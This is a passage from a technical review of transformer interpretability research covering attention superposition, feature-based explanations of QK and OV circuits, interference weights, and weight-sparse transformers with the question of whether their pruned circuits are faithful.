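The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate and about 1.6 for two half-open gates, so it is lower when a single head handles a pair. The researchers also fixed the scale of the value and output weights, because otherwise the model could have kept every gate almost closed and enlarged those weights to compensate.

In one experiment, the original four-head model had learned five skip-trigrams. Four were each in a single head, and the fifth needed all four heads. In the eight-head gated block, each skip-trigram had its own head, and the block still gave the right answer after the researchers removed any or all of the other heads. The method also worked on the other models they tried, including some whose weights they had set by hand.

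The method has blind spots:

- The penalty applies only to heads that read the same source token, so it would miss the OV-coherent model, whose heads mostly read different ones.
- It compares heads within one layer and does not detect sharing between layers.
- Some information may be too large for one head, so that two must copy it together. Three such tasks could use heads 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 1. They could also use six heads in three separate pairs, which would be easier to interpret, but the penalty is the same for both.

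The replacement matches the original layer's outputs but might use a different algorithm. The original model might have used the predict-and-cancel method, whose two roles are simpler to describe than five separate skip-trigrams. The researchers did not investigate how their trained models worked, though they noticed that the heads did not seem to attend fully to the shared source token.

He et al. applied a similar idea to real language models. They replaced the 12 heads in each attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones. Each small head writes along a single direction, and only 64 are active for any token. About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to work that several original heads shared. For example, one uses induction to raise the probability of the word "you", and two original heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to this effect.

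The small heads are not fully separate, because groups of 64 share one QK circuit. Smaller QK circuits made the replacement noticeably less accurate. The estimate of a quarter also depends on how this method divides the layer.

### What Anthropic tried on language models

Anthropic made attention superposition a team priority in 2024. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported several attempts to study it in real models and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

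The team began with a replacement layer of many heads, penalised for complicated QK and OV matrices. Some heads implemented recognisable skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were always messy. The team could not resolve the training problems. The method had many settings, was hard to run efficiently with many heads, and lacked a clear measure for comparing versions. They still thought the method could probably be made to work, but moved on to narrower experiments.

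The more successful method was the multitoken transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from a large set of features. Each feature has its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. The team trained one with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

Jermyn and colleagues then restricted each feature to a single head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They said this moderately raised their confidence in attention superposition. That caution seems fair, since a feature that can combine several heads has more freedom and should do somewhat better even without superposition.

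They also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, needed about half as many active features when it represented the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together rather than separately. Methods applied to one layer at a time, such as gated attention blocks, would miss this kind of sharing.

The team found that features varied smoothly in size, from narrow ones that move a single direction, as in a skip-trigram, to broad ones that copy a lot of information. They had expected two distinct groups.

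Apart from the replacement layer, these methods could not explain why a head attends where it does, because they take the attention patterns from the original model. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the attention scores from matched pairs of query features and key features. With one direction per feature, they could not reproduce the patterns accurately using a reasonable number of active features. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help. They suspected that single directions are not enough and turned to features with several dimensions.

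### How much can a layer's heads store?

Theory gives another reason to expect heads to hold many tasks at once. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations between tokens a layer's queries and keys can store. The layer must learn a fixed list of $m'$ relations among $m$ tokens, such as "B should attend to A", and then find the related tokens in any text. The limited resource is the total key dimension $D_K$, the number of heads times the dimension of each.

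Adler proves that the budget has to grow at least as fast as

$$\frac{m'}{d_\text{model}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'} .$$

The logarithm, multiplied by $m'$, is roughly the information needed to say which $m'$ of the $m^2$ possible pairs are on the list. The query and key weights, whose number is proportional to $d_\text{model} D_K$, have to store that information. Explicit constructions come close to this limit in a simplified model where a relation counts as found if any head's score exceeds a threshold.

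In the simplest construction, each token has its own dimension and attends to one target. The target's key is a random list of $d_\text{head}$ ones and minus ones, and the token's query is the same list. A matching pair scores $d_\text{head}$, while a mismatched pair typically scores about $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$. For a head of dimension 64, these scores are 64 and 8. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion mismatched pairs, and the largest score among them would be around 48. This is still below 64, so a single head can store one relation for each token.

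Real embeddings overlap, so each query and key picks up parts of the others stored in the same head. A rough calculation shows how this favours several heads. If $h$ heads divide $m$ relations equally, the ratio of a matching score to the typical noise is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_K/h}}{1 + m/(h\, d_\text{model})} .$$

With more heads, each head handles fewer relations, which reduces the noise, but it also has fewer dimensions. The ratio is highest when $h = m/d_\text{model}$, or about 65 heads for 50,000 tokens and a stream of 768. This agrees with Adler's finding that the best number of heads grows in proportion to $m/d_\text{model}$ in the simplified model. The advantage of several heads persisted in experiments with softmax and with a full transformer layer trained on frozen GPT-2 embeddings.

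Adler's account may explain why researchers can often remove heads from trained models with little loss. A layer may have more capacity than it uses, and repeating an important relation in several heads could reduce noise. The account is consistent with these observations, but Adler did not test it on trained language models.

The OV side has its own limit. Wong measures the size of a set of facts by its rank, the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to the whole table of subjects, relations and answers. A comparable estimate for an attention layer is

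$$d_\text{model} + (\text{number of heads}) \times (\text{value dimension}) .$$

How much a layer can memorise depends heavily on how confident its predictions must be. Layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorise sets of rank 80 when the correct answer only had to have the highest logit, but when it needed a probability of at least 95%, a layer could only memorise sets of about one to two times its own rank.

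More heads do not always make up for small ones. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, study the task of finding which of several vectors is closest to a given one. All vectors have length 1, so the squared distance is

$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x^T y ,$$

and the closest vector has the largest dot product. One head of full rank can do this by setting $W_{QK}$ to a large multiple of the identity matrix and copying whatever it attends to. It works for any number of vectors.

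A head of rank $r$ compares the vectors along only $r$ directions, while the task treats all $d$ directions alike. Amsel and colleagues prove that the number of such heads a single layer needs for high accuracy grows exponentially with $d-r$, even with two candidates. For a fixed, moderate accuracy, it grows as a power of $d/r$. Even a rough approximation of a more complicated function, built from many nearest-neighbour comparisons, requires either exponentially many low-rank heads or exponentially large output weights.

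Extra layers can help low-rank heads. When there are two candidates, a random rank-1 head picks the right one slightly more than half the time, and a second layer can take a majority vote across many such heads. But the known constructions may not extend to long texts. In experiments with standard multi-layer transformers and 64-dimensional inputs, full-rank heads clearly outperformed low-rank ones, even when the low-rank models had many more attention parameters.

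Amsel and colleagues' result need not contradict Adler's preference for many small heads, because the tasks differ. Adler's heads store a list of relations among a fixed set of tokens, and random codes can keep those apart in a few dimensions. In the nearest-neighbour task, heads have to handle vectors pointing in any direction, and the proofs rely on that symmetry. Amsel and colleagues leave open whether similar limits apply to text, where the inputs come from a finite vocabulary.

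## Can attention be explained by features instead of tokens?

A first-layer head reads only embeddings, so a table of tokens covers everything it can respond to. Deeper heads read the sum of the embedding and every earlier layer's output. Path expansion can split this sum into separate parts only if the model has no MLP layers. After one layer of 12 heads, the vector at each position has 13 parts, one from the embedding and one from each head. After two layers it has 169, so a third-layer attention score, which multiplies two such vectors, has 169², or 28,561, terms.

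The vectors also come to hold information that no single token represents. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally", the vector at "Sally" can encode that this is an aunt's name, which has no column in the embedding matrix. Researchers therefore use features to describe what a deeper head reads.

The usual way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. It calculates an activation $a_m \ge 0$ for each of its features and rebuilds the vector from learned directions $f_m$:

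$$x = \beta + \sum_m a_m f_m + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training reduces the error but also penalises activations, so only a few features are active at a time. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder with 24,576 features for GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, or 32 per dimension. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

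Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on the output of attention layers. Jermyn and colleagues found the resulting features broadly interpretable. These features describe the heads' output, but they don't explain why the heads attended where they did.

### The two circuits in feature terms

In a July 2025 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah described the circuits from the 2021 paper in terms of features. For a property X, such as "this token is 'urs'", the feature X is active where the property holds, prev(X) is active where it held one token earlier, and say(X) makes the model produce an output with that property. Olah thinks the directions for prev(X) and say(X) are often linear transformations of the direction for X, which would let an OV matrix convert one into another.

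| Head | Circuit | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head | OV | X to say(X) |
| Previous-token head | OV | X to prev(X) |
| Induction head | OV | X to say(X) |
| Induction head | QK | X in the query with prev(X) in the key |
| Induction head | QK | prev(Y) in the query with prev(prev(Y)) in the key |

The last row covers longer matches. In a text "Y X Z … Y X", the query at the second X contains X and prev(Y). The key at Z contains prev(X) and prev(prev(Y)), so it matches twice and gets a higher score than a token that followed an X without Y before it. Redwood's scrubbing experiments had suggested this kind of matching.

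Olah's description also explains why eigenvalues of token tables worked as a test for copying. In a small model, a token's embedding is close to the feature X for that token, and its row of the unembedding is close to say(X). The table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ shows how the OV circuit connects X to say(X). In a copying head, this table is roughly diagonal with positive entries, so its eigenvalues are positive. In a large model, most features are not tokens, so the table leaves out most of what the head can read and write.

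### An attention score as a sum over feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used features to explain individual attention scores, in a method they call QK attribution. It starts by writing the stream at the destination and at the source as sums of features:

$$x_i = \beta + \sum_m a_m f_m + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \beta + \sum_n b_n g_n + \varepsilon_j$$

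The directions $f_m$ and $g_n$ come from the same autoencoder, and the different letters only keep the two sides apart. Substituting both sums into $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^T W_{QK}\, g_n + \sum_n b_n\, \beta^T W_{QK}\, g_n + \sum_m a_m f_m^T W_{QK}\,\beta + \beta^T W_{QK}\,\beta + (\text{terms with } \varepsilon).$$

In the main sum, $f_m^T W_{QK}\, g_n$ is a fixed number for each pair of features, while the activations $a_m$ and $b_n$ depend on the text. If the model uses layer normalisation, we must first treat its divisors as constants. The number for each pair also depends on the distance between the tokens if the model uses rotary positions.

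The third and fourth groups are the same for every source, so the softmax cancels them, but the second group does affect the pattern. Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, the constant part of the query interacted with a "correct answer" feature in the keys. The heads involved therefore tended to attend to correct answers even without a query feature that selected for them.

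For a worked case, take a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary". Haiku continues it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues saw two separate matches between the last "Mary" and the earlier "Sue". The pairs of features below are theirs, but the numbers are invented:

| Query feature at "Mary" | Key feature at "Sue" | $a$ | $b$ | Fixed weight | Contribution |
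|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the token "Mary" | token after "Mary" | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| the token "Mary" | name of an aunt or uncle | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | token after "Mary" | 1 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | name of an aunt or uncle | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The four pairs add 9.1 to the score, and nearly all of it comes from two of them. Those two pairs are also independent. If $W_{QK}$ had rank 1, each fixed weight would be a number for the query feature times a number for the key feature, and $2.0 \times 1.5$ would have to equal $0.1 \times (-0.2)$. It doesn't, so $W_{QK}$ must have rank at least 2. Kamath and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the weak cross terms in the real attributions, and added that many other pairs contribute too.

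They tested the method by intervening on a shorter prompt about "Aunt Sally". In a chosen set of heads, they removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally" and left the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. This required changing about 3–10% of the model's heads at once, apparently because later heads began attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

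To choose the heads, they measured how much each one carried from a source feature to a destination feature in the next layer. For features $f_s$ and $f_t$ with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$A^h_{ij}\; a_s a_t\; f_t^T\, W^h_{OV}\, f_s .$$

This is the OV circuit written in features. The number of possible routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so Kamath and colleagues trained an autoencoder at every layer and traced these routes one layer at a time. However, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, and explanations of those steps may hold only for inputs close to the text being studied.

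### Why an explained score does not explain the head

Only a few features are active at any position, which keeps the list of pairs manageable. If 50 are active at each of two positions, there are 2,500 pairs to rank. But the head has a fixed weight for every pair of features in the dictionary. A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 604 million pairs, and doubling its size quadruples that number.

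The ranking is specific to one text because it depends on the activations for that text. A feature pair that ranks near the top for one text may play no part in another. Kamath and colleagues therefore name heads by what they do on the prompt under study and expect them to do other things on other prompts.

The rival sources matter as well. If source $k$ has feature activations $c_n$, then, leaving out bias and error terms,

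$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = \sum_{m,n} a_m\,(b_n - c_n)\, f_m^T W_{QK}\, g_n .$$

A feature equally active at both sources cancels out, so this sum contains only what distinguishes them. But at the end of a 2,000-token text, each source can be compared with 1,999 others. Kamath and colleagues can inspect any of these comparisons and have sometimes found interesting inhibition that way, but they have no automatic method for selecting the ones that matter.

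A short list of contributions is not guaranteed either. In Franco and colleagues' toy model, a few singular directions were enough to explain attention only when the two tokens contained at least one feature pair that the head had learned to match. A long list of small contributions may therefore mean that the tokens contain no such pair.

### Dictionaries that reproduce the attention pattern

Most of the 604 million pairs probably never affect where a head attends. Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to find the ones that do, in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0).

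Wynrow and Sharkey trained two dictionaries together, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention pattern. Each had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active at a time. An ordinary autoencoder would be trained to reconstruct every query and key exactly, which wastes much of its capacity on differences that hardly affect attention. For example, if three sources have scores of 10, −3 and −6, the last two differ by 3, but each gets less than 0.001% of the attention.

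For 12 heads, two such dictionaries give a table of about 69 million fixed weights. Keeping only the largest weights doesn't work, because two features with a large weight may always be weakly active or may never occur together in the right order. So the researchers trained a mask over the table, with a penalty that pushed entries towards zero as long as the attention pattern stayed accurate. The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 entries, less than 0.1% of the table.

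That figure flatters the method somewhat, because most features had died, meaning that they were never active:

| Features still active, out of 2,400 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 144 | 157 | 270 |
| Keys | 524 | 256 | 466 |

The mask removed 80–90% of the pairs among features that were still active. Wynrow and Sharkey suggest that attention may use surprisingly few of the stream's features, but they also suspect their training was imperfect, since they did nothing to revive dead features. One query feature, which was active very often, connected strongly to a key feature active only at the start marker. This query feature may send heads to their resting position.

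With the reconstructed patterns, GPT-2 recovered almost all of the performance it lost when the researchers set the patterns to zero. This is a lenient test because zeroing the patterns did little harm. Many feature pairs also remained hard to interpret. Training the mask still starts from the full table, which grows quadratically with dictionary size.

Jermyn and colleagues had less success rebuilding scores from single directions. This may be partly because they let each query feature interact with only one key feature, while Wynrow and Sharkey let any query feature interact with any key feature. Allowing all these interactions also makes the result harder to interpret.

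### Contrastive covariances

A researcher who already knows which feature to look for can do without a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare each query $q$ with two keys. The key $k_+$ has the same value of the feature as the query, the key $k_-$ has a different value, and the two keys otherwise agree. Averaging over many such cases gives

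$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k_+^T\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k_-^T\right].$$

Suppose a query contains two independent features, $q = Q_1 z_1 + Q_2 z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The keys have the same form, with directions $K_1$ and $K_2$. Both keys get the same random value of the second feature, so its contribution cancels in the subtraction. For the first feature, the product of the query's value and the key's value is always 1 in a match and always −1 in a mismatch, so the subtraction leaves $\Delta C = 2\,Q_1 K_1^T$. This matrix contains the feature's direction in queries and its direction in keys. If the feature has several dimensions, the rank of $\Delta C$ gives their number and SVD gives the directions.

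Lee and colleagues first tried the method on single heads they had trained on a retrieval task. Each input had 16 vectors of 32 dimensions, and each vector encoded two random codes and one of ten labels. A separate selector vector encoded the target's two codes through different linear maps, and the head had to return the label of the vector with the matching codes. Head dimensions were 8 or 16, and most settings reached 99% accuracy. In one 16-dimensional head, with codes of three and five binary entries, the method recovered the eight corners of a cube, one for each possible value of the shorter code.

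The method found the right number of dimensions for both codes when they fitted into the head together. When they didn't, the head stored them in overlapping dimensions and the estimates were wrong. As a causal test, the team swapped the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both codes moved all the attention from the correct vector to the other one, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. This comparison is not very informative when the codes nearly fill the head, because a random swap then exchanges almost the whole key too.

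The researchers also tested the method on Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one experiment, each of 3,000 prompts described nine objects in nine labelled boxes, and the model had to name the box that held a particular object. In the Llama heads that found the right box, the method separated two signals. Two or three dimensions usually represented the order in which the object appeared, and nine or ten represented which object it was. Swapping both signals between two keys moved most of the attention from one key to the other.

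The attention score is linear in the query, so a researcher could also split it into a part from the order, a part from the object and a remainder. The remainder shows how much of the score these two features leave unexplained. If the two subspaces overlap, though, the shared part counts toward whichever one the researcher takes out first.

The method's main limitation is that a person has to choose the feature, and that choice may not match the features the model uses. In the retrieval task, Lee and colleagues defined each code as one feature, but heads with enough capacity could treat its entries as separate features. The method recovered the subspace for the whole code but did not show that the heads had divided it further.

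### Rules for when a feature is active

Friedman and colleagues describe a head's output features by rules that a person can read. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and looked for three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates an output feature when one feature occurs earlier and another at the present token. For example, one output feature is active at "then" when "If" has appeared before it.
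- An absence rule suppresses the output feature when a distracting feature also occurs earlier.
- A counting rule depends on how often something has occurred. One head in the first layer has an output feature that tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

For each output feature, they used the weights to select the 100 source features that raised it most and, for each of these, the 100 destination features with the strongest attention to it. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by gradients on a small set of texts. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Later layers needed more rules, and the predictions there were worse.

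The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a test rarely includes near misses, which would expose rules that are too broad.

The absence rules bear on the dispute between Shlegeris and Olah because they are a case of sources competing for attention in a trained language model. One first-layer feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" is also in the text, it gets a higher attention score than "://" and draws attention away from it, but it has little direct effect on the feature, so the feature turns off. By a rough estimate based only on each feature's strongest pair, more than a quarter of the first-layer features had a possible distractor of this kind. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched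 a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. Adding distractors to the start of a text made the output feature less active, and each extra copy reduced its activation further.

The selection procedure assumes that the source feature that attracts attention also produces the output, but these could be different features. For example, a head could attend to the previous token because of its position and then write something because that token is an adjective. Jermyn and colleagues found what they considered weak evidence that the same feature usually does both. Features trained on both where information moves and what it contains were somewhat easier to interpret than ordinary autoencoder features moved through a head.

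### Interference weights

The weight $f_m^T W_{QK}\, g_n$ does not depend on any text, so we might be able to read a head's behaviour directly from a table of these weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses this approach to classify features by their role in attention. A "query specialist" concentrates its attention on a few key features in at least one head, and a "key hub" receives strong attention from several query features.

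Such a table contains false connections even if the features are exactly right. Features in superposition overlap, so a head that responds to one feature also responds a little to its neighbours. Suppose a head has learned only to connect months with the numbers that follow them, and $W_{QK} = f_1 g_1^T$, where $f_1$ is the month feature and $g_1$ the number feature, both of length 1. Let a chess feature $f_2$ overlap with $f_1$ by 0.2. Then

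$$f_2^T W_{QK}\, g_1 = (f_2 \cdot f_1)(g_1 \cdot g_1) = 0.2 ,$$

and the table connects chess with numbers although the head has no use for that connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call entries like this interference weights.

Their model has no attention. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions with a matrix $W$ and tries to recover them with its transpose, so the effective weights between features are $U = W^T W$, followed by a bias and a ReLU. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself. A smaller case shows what happens instead. Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, give

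$$U = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

With no bias, if only the first feature is active, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes the errors by setting the negative outputs to zero. If the first two features are both active, their outputs are each 0.5 instead of 1. The negative weights do nothing useful, but they cause few errors if features are rarely active together.

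With 100 features in 20 dimensions, interference is unavoidable. If every feature has length 1, the eigenvalues of $U$ add up to 100, and at most 20 of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared entries of $U$, is then at least $100^2/20 = 500$. The diagonal contributes only 100, so the squares of the other 9,900 entries add up to at least 400. The root-mean-square size of those entries is therefore at least 0.2.

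In this first model, the useful weights could be identified by their size. When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy from another random seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They then built a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which many features had to connect to others. In that model, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them.

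One can properly identify an interference weight by removing it and checking whether the loss rises. Another definition compares it with the weight that training would produce if the features did not have to share dimensions. Both methods take far too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model. Olah and colleagues tested measures that need less computation, such as how often a weight has an effect and how large that effect is on average. These looked more promising for keeping the weights that matter most for the loss than for finding every useful weight.

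This problem may already affect attempts to explain attention layers by features. A researcher used only the weights to connect features through one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found that the strongest OV connection in one head ran from a feature for the word "little" to a feature for mathematical equations. The researcher couldn't explain the connection. It could be interference, or the features could be mislabeled, since many of the automatic labels were poor.

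A list of feature pairs for one text avoids many of these false connections because it leaves out pairs that are not active together. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason Anthropic turned to explaining single examples. They think interference weights can probably be ignored when studying what a model has learned to do, but they are not fully convinced. The false connections are still part of the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

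### Which circuit is harder?

Researchers disagree about whether the QK or the OV circuit is harder to interpret. Wynrow and Sharkey expect the OV circuit to be much simpler to decompose than the QK circuit, because it involves neither a product of two positions nor a softmax. Jermyn and colleagues consider attention patterns the core remaining problem. *Legible-by-Construction*, which proposes a modified attention layer, calls the OV circuit the opaque half.

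The disagreement mostly disappears once one separates two questions. The QK circuit is easy if one wants to know *where* a head attended, because the attention pattern can be plotted. It is hard if one wants to know *why* the head attended there. In the multiple-choice example, a plot would show attention on the right answer but not the "correct answer" feature that attracted it. The same two questions apply to the OV circuit:

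| Circuit | What happened on this text? | Which features caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| QK | plot the attention pattern | add up pairs of features for every source, then compare the sources |
| OV | calculate the vector that the head added | with attention fixed, add up one term for each active source feature |

By number of terms, the QK circuit is harder to explain than the OV circuit. If 50 features are active at each position, explaining one attention score takes 2,500 terms, one for each pair of query-side and key-side features. Explaining the attention weight takes another 2,500 for every other source position. For a given attention weight, a source's effect on one output feature has only 50 terms.

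The evidence in *Legible-by-Construction* that the OV circuit is opaque comes mainly from reading it in tokens. A conventional model continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". When the researcher translated the attention heads' outputs into tokens, the top results were incoherent and "worst" ranked below 44,000th. This is an obstacle to reading OV circuits through the unembedding, but the paper attributes the failure to the choice of basis and does not show that the circuit would stay opaque with a good set of features.

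## Can a transformer be trained so that its circuits are easier to read?

Gated attention blocks and dictionaries of features both start from a finished model and look for a better description of it. Another option is to change the training so that the model has fewer connections to explain. Researchers have restricted three different things:

| What training restricts | Starting point | Model size | What the researchers count |
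|---|---|---|---|
| how many weights are not zero | a new model | up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | connections needed for a task |
| how many pairs of tokens a head connects | an existing model | 124 million and 7 billion weights | heads and token pairs needed for a task |
| the range of a head's values | a new model | 125 million weights | value channels that switch clearly on and off |

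### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction they kept over the first half of training.

The zeros give individual coordinates a meaning that they lack in an ordinary transformer. Almost any rotation of a sparse model's residual stream would fill its mostly zero matrices with non-zero entries, so it is reasonable to ask what the stream's 300th coordinate represents. The team also used a form of layer normalisation that does not subtract the mean, because subtracting it would make zeros non-zero.

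Most of the models had eight layers, including MLP layers, with a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and heads of dimension 16. They learned to predict Python code. A separate dense table added bigram statistics directly to the logits, much as the direct path does in a one-layer model, so the sparse weights did not have to store those statistics.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that still reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It froze all other nodes at their average activation. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of a query, key or value, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The researchers then counted the edges, meaning the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes.

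By this count, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. Setting more weights to zero shrank the circuits further but made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

### A circuit that closes strings

In one task, a Python string has opened with a single or a double quote, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found has 12 nodes and nine edges. The first MLP layer writes two numbers at the opening quote. One is positive for both kinds of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head then uses three channels:

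- The key channel reads the first number, so it is large at the opening quote.
- The query channel has the same positive value at the last token whatever the string contains.
- The value channel reads the second number, which carries the type of quote.

Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 4 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The scores are then 8 and 0, so the opening quote gets 99% of the attention. If the value there is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head outputs about 0.99 or −0.99. The sign of the output determines which closing quote gets the higher logit.

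With a constant query, the head can't detect that a string has ended. The task doesn't require this, since the model only has to predict which of two closing quotes comes next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses the quote, but not how it determines when to close the string.

The constant query is an approximation. Across the full range of training text, fixing the query increased the loss by 18% of the increase caused by setting it to zero. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit also have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task does not use most of them.

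Another circuit relies on K-composition, as an induction head does. The model must follow the variable `current` with `.add` if it holds a set and `+=` if it holds a string. One head copies the name `current` to the position of the `set()` or `""` that defines it. A later head matches `current` in its query with `current` in its key, attends to that position and copies the type. Gao and colleagues were less sure of this account and called the circuit only partially interpretable.

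### A smaller graph or a shorter explanation?

A circuit with few edges can still need a long explanation if its nodes carry finely graded quantities. Gao and colleagues tested for this by restricting every node in a circuit to two values, low and high. This often worked, but it generally worked less well in models with sparser weights, even though those models had smaller circuits. More sparsity therefore looks helpful by edge count but generally unhelpful by the two-value test. However, some nodes that a person can easily understand fail this test, such as one with three clear levels for code outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

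Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a short description of each weight. They removed one weight at a time and gave a language model the passages where the transformer's predictions changed most. The language model wrote small Python functions to identify those places, such as one that checks whether the token is `import` or `from`. A description passed if restoring the weight only where the function applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%.

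On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from the OpenAI model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model. The rate was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the second one, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. So sparse training makes a larger share of weights describable, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models have no short description of this kind. The true share of describable weights may be higher, because the functions could only test nearby tokens. The sample came from MLP layers, so it provides no direct evidence about QK or OV circuits.

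These descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can also make an explanation longer. One neuron appeared to detect numbers, but its nine input weights had separate descriptions, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Together, the nine descriptions are more accurate than "detects numbers" but harder to remember.

### Does the pruned circuit belong to the model?

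Pruning can find a circuit that solves a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits. But in one task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, pruning removed the head's QK circuit entirely.

In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned model it attends equally to every token. The pruned model still gets the answer because the remaining value channels are active almost only at names, so averaging over the text weakens the signal without changing its sign. The final layer normalisation can then scale the weak signal back up. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

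Drori found other signs that the circuits were unfaithful:

- Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which a male name had to lead to "is" and a female name to "when". The real pronoun task needed about ten.
- Some nodes had a different role after pruning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.
- In a task with two names, the pronoun had to match the first. Drori pruned on prompts where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many runs found a circuit that failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts.

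Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

Their best evidence for a circuit comes from testing its predictions on the unpruned model. The circuit determines whether a list is closed with `]` or `]]`. One head attends almost equally to all tokens and averages a value that marks opening brackets. A second head uses a high average to detect a nested list, which needs `]]`. Two marked brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with `]`. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists,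 and so did dense models of similar ability.

This suggests that sparse and dense models may solve the task in similar ways. Gao and colleagues also found that the two have difficulty with mostly the same tokens. Neither result shows that the circuits match, because different mechanisms can produce the same errors.

To compare sparse and dense models more directly, researchers trained a sparse model together with a dense four-layer model and "bridges", which translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single, then translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents the type of quote in a way that affects its output, but the test does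 not establish that it uses the same query, key and value channels as the sparse model.

### Removing connections from an existing model

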